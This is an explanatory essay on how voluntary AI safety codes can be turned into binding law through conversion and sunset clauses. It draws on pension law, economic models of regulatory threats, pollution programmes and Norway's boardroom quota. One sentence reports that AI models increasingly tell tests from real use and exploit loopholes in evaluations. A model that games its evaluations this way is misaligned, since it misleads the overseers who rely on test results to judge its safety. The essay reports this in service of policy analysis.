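# Sunset and conversion clauses that make voluntary AI safety rules binding later

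## How a voluntary rule is written to become binding later

A conversion clause, announced while a rule is still voluntary, sets out when and how the rule will become law. Governments use these clauses when they want safety rules soon but cannot yet legislate, either because officials don't know enough to write a good law or because a law would not pass. They accept promises from firms in the meantime, on condition that a law follows on a date or after an event that everyone knows in advance. The idea predates the current debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Dutch ministries have signed covenants with industry since the mid-1980s, and the OECD's 2002 survey *Regulatory Alternatives* lists temporary use until legislation passes as one of the purposes of such covenants.

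Both obstacles apply to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that moves slowly may expose citizens to harm, while one that moves before it understands the technology may write a poor rule. Binding rules also lack the votes to pass, at least in Washington. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require a risk review before anyone deploys AI in areas such as hiring and housing. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote by September 2026.

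### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call rules without legal force soft law and binding ones hard law, but the difference is one of degree. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to apply. Law becomes softer as any of these three elements weakens, so a government that converts a voluntary rule can harden one element and leave the others soft. For example, a statute could require every AI developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, but let the developer decide what the policy says. The obligation would be fully binding, but its precision would depend on what the developer wrote.

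Liu describes a trade-off between soft law and hard law. Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, and firms that helped write it have less reason to fight it. But a firm that abandons it faces no legal penalty, and outsiders often can't tell who is complying. Courts can enforce hard law, but it can be out of date while the bill is still in committee. A conversion clause is an attempt to adopt a rule quickly as soft law and make it legally enforceable later.

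Even in the early stage, "voluntary" is not quite the right word. *Voluntary Codes and the Consumer Interest* (Industry Canada, 1996) calls it "something of a misnomer", since firms typically adopt codes in response to a real or perceived threat, such as a new law or a boycott.

### The terms, with one invented case

Writers on regulation use terms loosely. Terry (2022), in *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework*, points out that "industry code" can mean anything from a trade association's unenforced ethical statement to a legislated rule.

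Suppose five AI developers promise a ministry that, before releasing a new model, they will test whether it helps a novice make a dangerous virus. No law requires them to do this, so their promise is a *voluntary code*, which Industry Canada (1998) defines as a set of commitments, not required by legislation, that organisations make to influence or control behaviour.

A ministry might issue a voluntary rule on testing AI systems and announce the same day that testing will become a legal duty on 1 January 2029. The commitment to make the rule binding is a *conversion clause*, and the date is its *trigger*. The trigger is automatic if the duty takes effect on that date without further action, and discretionary if an official or parliament has to act first.

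Four more terms describe the machinery that drafters may add:

- A *sunset clause* ends a rule or arrangement on a date or event unless someone renews it. The five developers' agreement lapses at the end of 2028.
- A *fallback rule* is the binding rule that applies if the voluntary route fails; lawyers often say "backstop". If the developers abandon their tests, no company may release a model until a government laboratory has examined it.
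- A *reserve power* is legal authority to impose a rule that a government holds and has not yet used. Parliament has authorised the minister to order laboratory tests, and so far the minister has ordered none.
- Under *co-regulation*, industry writes the detailed rules and a public authority approves, enforces or replaces them. The developers draft the testing manual, and a regulator approves it and fines companies that depart from it.

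*Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), by Australia's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), places regulatory schemes on a scale according to how much law stands behind them. Self-regulation has no legal backstop. In what ACMA calls quasi-regulation, government influences the code but has no formal role in enforcing it. Co-regulation rests on legislation, and its forms include a reserve power to make a code mandatory and a duty on industry to have a code, with the government imposing its own if none appears. Under a reserve power, an industry that writes no code may go unpunished if the minister never uses the power.

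### Sunsets in opposite directions

Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, describe two reasons legislators put expiry dates on laws. In fields such as genetics and AI, the evidence may be too thin to support a lasting rule. An expiry date can also win over opponents, because they know they will get another chance to argue.

A sunset clause's effect depends on which rule it ends. If the developers' voluntary agreement lapses in 2028 and statutory testing then begins, the binding rule takes effect unless parliament acts to stop it. If statutory testing itself expires in 2032 unless parliament renews it, companies that dislike the tests can end them just by preventing a renewal vote.

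The UK's *Pension Schemes Act 2026* gives ministers a reserve power to make a voluntary pledge compulsory, and it contains two sunset clauses. The pledge is the Mansion House Accord of 2025, under which 17 pension providers promised to put 10% of their portfolios into unlisted assets, such as infrastructure and private companies, by 2030, half of it in the UK, according to the trade publication Pensions Expert. Baroness Sherlock, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, said the law should back the pledge because the industry wants to diversify but providers risk being undercut by competitors that keep costs low (Hansard, 2026). Ministers may use the power only once and, as the legal news service Mondaq notes, not before 2028. If they have not used it by the end of 2032, it lapses. If they have, the whole regime expires at the end of 2035.

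Both sunsets end binding authority rather than turn the accord into law. A provider that holds out until January 2033 can no longer be compelled under the power. Some peers still thought the power went too far. Baroness Altmann objected that Parliament would normally wait for proof of a market failure before legislating against one, while the government considered inaction the greater risk. Any government that writes its fallback rule in advance can expect the same objection.

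### Five choices in drafting a clause

Whoever drafts a conversion clause has to settle what sets it off, who decides that this has happened, whether the binding rule then follows automatically, what that rule contains and whom it covers. Possible triggers include these, again with invented examples:

| What sets it off | Example from AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Testing becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029 | The date arrives whether or not the code is working |
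| Share of firms | Fewer than nine in ten large developers have signed by then | Signing is cheap, so the share can look good while conduct is poor |
| A measured result | Any model scores above a set mark on a test of hacking skill | Developers hold the models, and may run the tests |
| An incident | An AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital | The harm comes first, and people may dispute the cause |
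| A regulator's failure to act | The regulator has issued no rule by 2029, so one in the statute applies | The statutory text may be stale by then |

Unless the trigger is a date, someone has to judge whether it has been met. The choice of judge can matter as much as the trigger, because a developer whose own test results decide the question controls the evidence against itself. Ministers are the judges for the pension power. According to *Pension Schemes Act 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths, the government has said it does not intend to use the power unless providers fail to implement the accord's targets satisfactorily, so much depends on how ministers interpret "satisfactorily". They must also report on the effects beforehand and get Parliament's approval for the regulations.

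Discretion over when a rule becomes binding lets an official spare firms a rule that has become pointless, but it also gives firms someone to lobby, and the official may never act. In a foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, Philip Norton uses the phrase "law but not law" for sections of British Acts that Parliament has passed but no minister has brought into force. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix a date for Easter, is a famous example. An automatic trigger puts the burden on those who want to stop the rule, though a later legislature can still change it. The American tax cuts of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, but their Republican backers began attacking the expiry dates almost as soon as the laws had passed.

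A promise to legislate that has no trigger is weaker than a sunset or conversion clause. Liu recounts that President Obama published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and promised to work with Congress to put its principles into law. His administration drafted a bill in 2015, but industry called it excessive, privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

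The binding rule can match the voluntary code, exceed it or be left undecided until later. Parliament matched its pensions rule to the accord and made that a ceiling, so ministers may never require more than the accord's 10%, with 5% in British assets. Economists have modelled a bargaining argument that a fallback rule much harsher than the code would give firms a stronger motive to make the code work. If the rule is left undecided, firms don't know what they are trying to avoid.

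A clause's coverage matters because firms can free-ride, leaving the effort to others while still enjoying the absence of regulation. A clause that binds only the signatories puts the firms that volunteered at a disadvantage. The OECD survey describes a power under Danish law for ministers to make a voluntary agreement enforceable and extend it to firms in the industry that never joined.

Coverage also depends on whom a government can compel. The US standards agency NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and in 2017, as Liu recounts, the White House gave federal agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it. Procurement rules extended the framework to government contractors. It generally remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, because the executive branch had no budget or contract to withhold from them.

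Drafters of AI rules do not agree on whom the rules should cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that countries and American states differ on key definitions and on scope.

### Why the baseline is hard to choose for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

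Voluntary codes are an obvious starting point for a law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a common path, which aviation also took: companies write internal policies, governments and industry agree on shared goals, workable practices become the norm, and legislators codify the norm if too few firms follow it or if it proves insufficient. The later law may copy the baseline, which is the level of protection that the voluntary code sets.

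Aviation had decades to turn voluntary rules into binding ones, whereas Wildeford observes that AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. The British pension power gives ministers until seven years after the accord to act, and an AI code on the same timetable would have to stay useful through two or three such jumps. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test that a code names in 2026 may measure little by the time it becomes compulsory.

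Drafters can respond by writing regular reviews into the code to "raise the bar," in Industry Canada's phrase, which works if someone at the review insists on raising it. Alternatively, the law can refer to whatever the leading companies currently do, which keeps the rule up to date but lets those companies lower the legal standard by lowering their own. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that all three of the top companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways past them over the past two years.

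### Three questions for every case

One of the three questions that apply to any conversion clause, whether it concerns company boards, drinks cans or AI models, is whether the prospect of a mandate raised compliance. Answering it requires comparing what firms did with what they would have done anyway, and a list of signatures is a poor substitute for that comparison.

A voluntary arrangement may encourage delay. Industry Canada warned that voluntary agreements can block or hold up laws that the public needs. Legislators may treat a code as a reason to move on to other issues. Firms also have a reason to wait, since a company that spends early may build the wrong thing if the final text differs from the draft.

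The hardest question is whether the rule that became law was weaker than it could have been, because the stricter law it would be compared with was never passed. Earlier drafts, stricter rules in other countries and what the best firms already do all give partial evidence. A law that matches the voluntary code is not necessarily weak, since the code may have been demanding and the law also binds firms that never signed it.

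## What models, experiments and studies say about threatened regulation

For decades governments have asked polluters to cut pollution voluntarily while hinting that a law would follow if they refused. As a result, most of the economic theory and tests of regulatory threats are about pollution.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) sets out a model that much later work builds on. A regulator offers to stop seeking a law if a firm cuts its pollution by an agreed amount. If they cannot agree, the legislature passes a law with a probability known to both. The firm accepts a deal only if it costs no more than the law's cost multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The regulator accepts only if the deal delivers at least as much as the legislature can be expected to.

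### The bargain, with numbers

The example below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the published models. Suppose a law would require a protection level of 10, and that meeting a legally required level *a* costs the firm *a* squared. Each extra unit of protection then costs more than the last, and level 10 costs 100. A voluntary deal lets the firm choose its own methods, which cuts the cost of any level by a fifth, to 0.8 times *a* squared.

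If the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing the deal costs the firm 50 on average. The firm will therefore accept any level up to about 7.9, where the cost, 0.8 times *a* squared, reaches 50. A regulator who cares only about protection expects an average level of 5 from the legislature, half of 10, and so accepts anything above 5.

| Threat | Expected cost of refusing | Most the firm accepts | Least the regulator accepts |
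|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring 10, 50% chance | 50 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Law requiring 10, certain | 100 | 11.2 | 10 |
| Law requiring 10, certain, in five years | 62 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Law requiring 14, 25% chance | 49 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

The third row uses discounting because a cost due in five years matters less to the firm than the same cost today. At a rate of 10% a year, a bill of 100 due in five years is equivalent to 62 now. The regulator's figure in that row assumes the same discount rate for future protection.

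Within each range, the outcome depends on who holds the bargaining power. In the first row, a regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 7.9. A firm in that position has to agree to only slightly more than 5, which costs it 20 instead of an expected 50. This difference of 2.9 is almost as much as the regulator would gain if a law with a 50% chance of passing were certain to pass.

A deal is possible even without the firm's 20% saving, and the firm in the first row would still accept up to 7.1. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, explain that because costs rise steeply with effort, a firm prefers a certain, moderate effort to a gamble between none and a lot. A deal also saves the regulator the work of getting a law through the legislature. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, a deal that suits both sides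 always exists.

The model predicts that firms promise more when a law is more likely and less when it is further off. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, every deal that both sides would accept falls between 5 and 7.9, short of the 10 that the law would have required. A legislature that later copies the voluntary code into statute would make that lower level binding. The voluntary level matches the law's only when the law is certain and near.

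A harsher fallback rule can get the firm to accept more, unless it becomes too unlikely to pass. Raising the threatened law from 10 to 12, still at a 50% chance, lifts the most the firm accepts to about 9.5. But firms fight harsh bills harder, and some models assume that stricter bills are less likely to pass. In the last row of the table, the law is far stricter but half as likely, and the firm accepts slightly less than in the first row.

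### Signing without complying

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the firm complies with the agreement. Glachant (2004) writes in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that, in practice, almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, apart from a few in the Netherlands and Belgium. If a firm breaks a non-binding agreement, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, which takes time.

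Suppose the firm in the example agrees to a level of 11, which would cost it 97, while the regulator holds in reserve a law that is certain to pass but takes five years. If the firm signs and does nothing, it faces the law in five years, which is equivalent to a cost of 62 today. That is less than 97, so the firm will sign and break the promise. In Glachant's model, such a firm will sign any agreement, because even a broken promise postpones the law. It will keep only promises that cost 62 or less, so the regulator gets a level of at most 8.8, regardless of what the agreement says.

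A regulator usually can't tell how heavily a firm discounts the future. A firm short of cash may break a promise that a more patient rival would keep. The regulator therefore chooses between a modest target that nearly every firm will meet and a tougher one that some will abandon.

In Glachant's model, the firm can also lobby. Legislators care about public welfare and campaign contributions, and the strictness of the law depends on the weight they give each. With Glachant's cost function, a legislature that puts 70% of the weight on public welfare passes a law 70% as strict as the ideal one.

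If agreements were enforceable, the firm would accept a stricter deal than the lobbied law to save what it would have spent on lobbying. The deal would therefore always beat the law, though it would still fall short of the ideal. When firms can break their promises, lobbying has two opposite effects. It weakens the law, which makes a voluntary deal better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the deal. Glachant concludes that agreements work best when legislators resist lobbying and firms are patient, or when legislators are easy to lobby and firms are impatient. In the second case, the law would be too weak to be worth having.

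### Acting early to stop the law

A firm may also regulate itself before anyone asks it to. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models a public that must spend time and money to organise a campaign for regulation. By regulating itself a little, a firm can make the campaign not worth organising.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, develop the idea into a three-step game. Industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily, and can't undo it later. An environmental group then decides whether to pay for a campaign. If the group campaigns, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with some probability. To prevent this, the industry needs to do just enough that the group would rather not campaign.

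In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a more likely law does not always bring more voluntary action. Suppose campaigning for a law costs a group a tenth of what the law would be worth to it. If the bill has a 12% chance of passing, industry can keep the group from campaigning by delivering 17% of the protection that the law would require, which is cheap, so it does. At 50% it would have to deliver 80%, and risking the law costs less, so it does nothing. At 90% it would have to deliver 89%, but the law is nearly certain otherwise, so it acts voluntarily again. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures, there might be a burst of voluntary action, then a lull, then another burst.

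They find a similar result when industry doesn't know how much a campaign would cost the opposing group, and so how strong the group is. In their simulations, where a bill has a 90% chance of passing once the group campaigns, more uncertainty raises voluntary action from 64% of the law's level to 74% if campaigns are expensive on average. Industry does extra in case the group turns out to be strong. If campaigns are cheap on average, more uncertainty lowers voluntary action from 90% to 78%. A strong group would then campaign no matter what industry did, so industry acts as if it faces a weak one. This qualifies the common advice in the literature that only a strong and credible threat gets results.

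A firm that acts early can also make the threatened law less likely. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has to make an effort to get a law passed, and it tries less hard when the firm has already acted, because a law would then add less. To continue the example, suppose the firm adopts a level of 4 on its own and this cuts the chance of the law from 50% to 30%. Refusing a deal now costs the firm about 39 on average instead of 50, and the highest level it will accept in a deal drops from 7.9 to 7.0. A company can therefore save more in the later negotiation than it spends on early voluntary measures.

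Fleckinger and Glachant find that early self-regulation lowers welfare when the regulator then negotiates a voluntary agreement, but raises it when legislation is the only alternative. Self-regulation makes no difference to welfare if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is but not how likely it is. The result fits the worry that voluntary AI safety policies could make legislation seem less urgent, although the model assumes that the regulator responds rationally to how much protection remains to be gained.

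### A fallback rule that copies the code

All these firms volunteer because doing so might prevent a law. A conversion clause triggered by a date removes that motive, since the rules become law however well the industry behaves. Lyon and Maxwell prove that in their model voluntary effort is never profitable unless it changes whether the group campaigns.

Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study the same problem in farm runoff, which regulators can measure in a lake but cannot trace to individual farms. The regulator announces a target for the lake. If farmers don't meet it voluntarily, the regulator imposes a permanent tax on the lake's pollution, at a rate that makes it worthwhile for them to meet the target from then on. The trigger is a measured result, and Segerson and Wu assume that the regulator carries out the threat.

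Whether the threat works depends on the pollution level at which the tax starts. If farmers pay tax only on pollution above the target, they will meet the target once the tax exists and owe nothing. A single farmer in that position does best by doing nothing in the first period and complying afterwards, which saves him the first period's abatement costs.

A dated conversion clause has the same flaw if the binding rule merely repeats the voluntary code. Suppose compliance costs a company 100 a year, the code starts in 2027 and the identical law starts in 2029. The company will pay 100 a year from 2029 in any case, so it saves 200 by ignoring the code until then. Real companies have reasons to start early that the model leaves out. They may need time to hire staff or rebuild a process, and their customers may care whether they follow the code. But the announced law adds only a deadline to those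 reasons.

Segerson and Wu's remedy is to make the fallback rule cost more than the code. They start the tax at a pollution level somewhat below the target, so farmers who triggered it keep paying even after they comply. Because the tax is permanent, it doesn't have to be large. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent annual tax bill of a tenth of one year's compliance cost is enough to cancel the gain from skipping a year. For the company that ignores its code for two years, an extra cost of about 21 a year would be enough.

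### Free-riding

Segerson and Miceli conclude that free-riding makes a voluntary agreement less likely when several firms are involved. Dawson and Segerson are more optimistic. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, they study an industry that faces a tax if it collectively misses a goal, and find that some firms will volunteer even though others stay out. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, but meeting the goal costs more than necessary because the volunteers make expensive cuts while the other firms leave cheap ones undone.

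In Segerson and Wu's model, farmers can all do their share, some can do extra while others free-ride, or none can do anything. Farmers do nothing when each expects no one else to cut pollution and meeting the target alone would cost more than the tax. A harsher tax makes this outcome less likely but gives willing farmers more reason to make up for unwilling ones. When farms differ, no starting tax level both gets everyone to do exactly their share and rules out free-riding.

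A retroactive tax solves both problems. If farmers know they will also be taxed on the first year's pollution, each farmer's best choice is to do his share from the start. But legislatures are reluctant to tax past pollution, and Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) argue in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* that doing so would destroy much of the political appeal of a voluntary scheme. The tax would also be hard to collect from firms that had since closed. They propose instead that the further the group misses the voluntary target, the lower the pollution level at which the later tax begins. A farmer who expects everyone else to do nothing still gains by cutting some pollution, because each unit he cuts reduces the future tax.

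### Laboratory tests

Suter and colleagues then tried these schemes on paid volunteers at Cornell University in 2006. Players were in groups of six, and each ran a firm with earnings modelled on those of a New York dairy farm. With no policy in force, each player earned most by emitting 20 units, or 120 for the group. The target was 72, a cut of 40%, which the group could reach at the lowest cost if everyone emitted 12.

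After five rounds without any policy, the players faced a scheme for 18 more. If the group met the target voluntarily, no one paid any tax. If it missed, every player paid a tax for three rounds, at 2,500 tokens for each unit of the *group's* emissions above a cutoff. The tax then ended so that the researchers could watch the group try again. Four groups played each version.

The penalty was large compared with the cost of cutting emissions. Cutting emissions to 12 cost a player about 6,700 tokens a round. Under the mildest tax, with a cutoff of 66, a group that met the target exactly would still have owed 45,000 tokens per player over the three tax rounds.

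| Tax after a miss | Could players talk? | Rounds out of 18 in which each group met the target voluntarily | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 66 | No | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Starts at 50 | No | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 5.75 |
| Starts lower the worse the miss | No | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 3.5 |
| Starts at 50 | Yes | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 17 |

The averages slightly exaggerate the failures, because a group that missed the target every time spent most rounds under the tax and got only five attempts. Still, eight of the twelve groups that couldn't talk never met the target voluntarily, and only two met it in more than six rounds.

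Most individual players did respond to the threat. In the first round under the scheme, 58 of the 72 players who couldn't talk to each other emitted 12 or less. But one or two holdouts are enough to make a group of six fail. If each player complies four times out of five, all six comply only about a quarter of the time. The paper suggests that most of the holdouts had misjudged the payoffs, since a similar share failed to cut emissions in a small trial where each player's result didn't depend on anyone else. The rest of the group then learned from the failure. Under the mildest tax, average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 in the first half of the scheme to 17.3 in the second.

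Players met the target nearly every time once they could talk to each other. In this last version, they had up to five minutes to talk before every fifth round. They could not make threats or side payments, and their agreements were not binding. The only miss happened because a player typed the wrong number.

The researchers also compared the threat with imposing the tax from the beginning, and measured how much of the possible gain to society each group achieved. Groups under the tax alone achieved 82%. Groups threatened with taxes achieved between 75% and 82% without conversation, which was not statistically different from the tax alone, and 98% with conversation.

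Two features of the experiment helped the threat work. The tax followed automatically, so no player could hope that a regulator would relent, and all six players had identical costs. Firms in real industries can talk through trade associations, but their costs often differ widely, and competition law limits what rivals may agree with each other.

### Studies of real firms

The effect of a threat is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because the firms that volunteer differ from those that don't. A company that was already cutting its pollution, for example, loses nothing by pledging to do so. Researchers try to correct for this by estimating which kinds of firm join and then comparing members with similar non-members.

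The most studied case is the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in 1991. The agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases reached the 1995 goal a year early, but the agency measured progress from 1988, so it counted cuts made up to three years before the programme began.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining the programme led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993, after allowing for the kinds of firm that joined. They concluded that firms joined partly for public recognition and partly in the hope of lower costs under future mandatory rules. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, concluded instead that the decline among participants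 followed a trend that had begun before the programme and would have continued without it. Innes and Sam (2008), however, found that participants did cut pollution and that the EPA inspected them less often afterwards, although the agency had described participation as "enforcement neutral".

These results leave the size of the programme's effect in doubt. If Innes and Sam are right, firms were motivated partly by the prospect of easier treatment under existing laws, rather than by fear of a new one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, also suggests that programmes of this kind, in which government supplies technical help and good publicity, may be weak tools that officials use when opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case the programme is itself a sign that the threat was weak. Consistent with this, the magazine Resources (2007)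 reports that most voluntary programmes cover pollutants that are not yet regulated and for which legal authority may be hard to get.

American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, their own code of environmental and safety practice, in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and made stricter regulation likely. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The code then had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short, and King and Lenox argue that it attracted companies that wanted the cover of membership.

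*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of the Responsible Care code from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not, the study used regulatory pressure on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. Regulatory pressure pushed companies to sign, much as Glachant's model would suggest, but signing did not bring compliance.

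Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, when the EPA offered lower penalties to companies that audited themselves and reported and corrected their own violations. Sites that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, and sites with poor records seldom improved. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

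This result fits poorly with the simple theory, in which a more explicit threat can only help. One possible explanation is that a company forced into a promise will do the minimum, while a company that expects inspectors anyway gains little by pretending to comply. However, the study covers compliance with existing laws, and a company waiting for a new law has no inspectors to expect.

Some direct evidence suggests that the prospect of new regulation changes conduct. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, reasoning that places with more members could more easily campaign for it. They found that firms reduced toxic releases more as membership grew. Membership may also reflect public attitudes that affect companies through their customers and staff, so the proxy doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

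*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) reviews the theory and evidence, and cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches are most likely to work alongside a strong regulatory threat. It also warns that threats raise difficulties that do not arise when a government pays firms to cut pollution. *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?* (Segerson 2013) lists three conditions, any one of which may be enough for voluntary approaches to work in farming: customers who will pay for cleaner products, substantial public money, or the political will to regulate if the voluntary approach fails. The handbook chapter *Calling All Volunteers* reports that participants free-ride less when a programme can monitor them and enforce its terms, but that most programmes lack the features to do so.

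### How much carries over from pollution to AI

The arguments about waiting and empty signatures apply most easily to AI, because they assume only a cost, a delay and a promise that no court will enforce. An AI developer that can postpone an expensive test until the law arrives faces the same choice as Segerson and Wu's farmer. The numerical estimates are a poor guide to how much an AI code would change conduct, and economists disagree about how much 33/50 itself did.

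AI differs from pollution in ways that make voluntary rules harder to rely on. Regulators can sample a lake, and American factories had to report their toxic releases every year whether or not they had joined a programme, whereas AI developers control most of the evidence about their own models. Pollution also adds up, so one farmer's extra effort can make up for another's neglect. If one careless developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, extra testing by the others doesn't cancel the harm. Dawson and Segerson's willing subgroup is therefore less reassuring for AI than for pollution.

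Companies in a race may discount the future far more heavily than 10% a year, since a product that leads the market today may be obsolete in two years. In the worked example, a law certain to arrive in five years leads the firm to accept a level of only about 5.8 at a 30% discount rate, down from 8.8 at 10%.

The assumption that voluntary protection costs less than legally required protection may be wrong. Much of a safety rule's burden on a developer comes from losing time to rivals who don't follow it, and a law that binds everyone removes that part of the burden. If voluntary protection costs a fifth more than legally required protection, a firm facing a certain, immediate law that requires a protection level of 10 will voluntarily accept only 9.1, and the regulator does better to legislate. The British minister made this argument for backing the pension providers' pledge with a legal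 power. A developer in that position might welcome a conversion clause, or at least oppose it less.

AI looks more favourable in one respect, because few companies build frontier models and their staff already meet at summits and in industry bodies. In the Cornell experiment, six people who could talk did far better than six who couldn't, although their agreement cost each of them the same.

None of the American programmes described here combined a published date, a stated rule and a known penalty for firms that did not comply. A government that announces all three in advance, as Norway did for its boardroom quota between 2003 and 2008, provides a fairer test of the theory.

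## Norway's boardroom quota, 2003 to 2008

In June 2003 Norway's centre-right government proposed that public limited companies should have about 40% of each sex on their boards. Norway had about 600 of these companies, which can sell shares to the public and list on the stock exchange. State-owned companies would have to comply in any case, but privately owned ones could avoid the law by reaching the target voluntarily by 2005.

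The companies covered by the quota were mostly far from meeting it. Women held 6% of their board seats in September 2002, according to *Government proposes gender quotas on company boards* (2003), an article from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life. Of the 611 companies with available figures, 470 had no women on the board.

### What Parliament passed

The Odelsting, the chamber of the Norwegian Parliament that then voted first on bills, adopted the quota on 27 November 2003, and the Act is dated 19 December. Stortinget's *Odelstingsbeslutning nr. 18* (2003), the text of the quota, sets the minimum number of women and men by board size. A board of five needs at least two women and two men, and a board of eight at least three of each. The text gives companies already registered when the quota took effect two years to adjust.

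The July 2005 test came from a promise by ministers, not from the Act. In *Innst. O. nr. 13 (2003-2004)*, the report of the Stortinget committee that examined the bill, members from two governing parties describe it as a political promise to business. Under the Act, the quota for privately owned companies starts when the King, in practice the government, decides, and no earlier than 1 September 2005. The date of the test was therefore known, but the government had discretion over whether to bring the quota into force. The promise also included no threshold for how many companies had to comply for the government to leave the quota unused.

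A single company could do little to avoid the quota, because it would still face it if the others missed the voluntary target. The quota also set the same target and gave companies two more years to meet it, which economists expect to weaken early effort.

Labour and the Socialist Left wanted the committee to start the quota on 1 January 2004, arguing that companies with 7.3% women on their boards could not get to 40% voluntarily. Existing companies would then have had until January 2006. They eventually had until January 2008, so the voluntary stage delayed the deadline by two years compared with that proposal. It doesn't seem to have weakened the rule itself, because a Labour government's 2001 draft already contained the 40% target and the exemption for private limited companies, the legal form that most small Norwegian firms use.

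On paper, the penalty was severe, since a court could dissolve a company whose board did not meet the quota. Campbell and Bohdanowicz's *Regulation of the gender composition of company boards in Europe* dates this penalty to December 2005, but according to the 2003 committee report, the ministry was already defending it against complaints that it was disproportionate. Company law had long allowed dissolution for other faults in a board's composition, and the ministry saw no reason to treat this one differently.

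Parliament also had the business register record the sex of every director from January 2004, whether or not the quota took effect. Ministers could therefore track progress without relying on companies' own reports.

### The count in July 2005

Two sources give different compliance figures for the same 519 companies. Statistics Norway's *Public limited companies, by requirement concerning employer representatives* (2005) counts 88 companies, or 17%, that had enough men and women among the directors chosen by their owners. A government fact sheet, *Norway Gender Representation on Company Boards* (2008), counts only the 68 companies, or 13.1%, that met every part of the law. Employees elect some directors in larger Norwegian companies, and the law applied a separate rule to them. Ten of the 20 companies that make up the difference failed that rule. The other ten probably failed on deputy directors,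 whom the law also covered.

Women held 14.6% of the board seats that owners filled and 24.4% of those that employees filled, according to Statistics Norway's *Numbers of and share of employer representatives and employee representatives* (2005). Their overall share was 15.5%, rounded to 16% in the fact sheet.

Accounts also differ on the deadline, and some give the end of 2005. The committee report contains both dates. Companies were to reach the target during 2005, and the government would judge by their progress up to 1 July.

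An election changed the government before ministers had decided whether the voluntary route had failed. The new centre-left government concluded in December 2005 that it had, and the quota took effect on 1 January 2006. That government included Labour and the Socialist Left, the parties that had opposed waiting. A government that disliked quotas would have had the same discretion, but with compliance at 13% or 17% it would have struggled to call the voluntary effort a success. If compliance had reached 70%, the question would have been much harder to settle.

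### Two voluntary years and two binding ones

The table's 2003 figure comes from the committee report, and its figures for compliance in July 2005 and for February 2008 come from the fact sheet. The rest are Statistics Norway's counts, from *Board of directors in public limited companies, by actors and gender* (2005) to *95 per cent fulfil gender requirements* (2008).

| Date | Women's share of board seats | Companies meeting the rule |
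|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | 7.3% | not counted |
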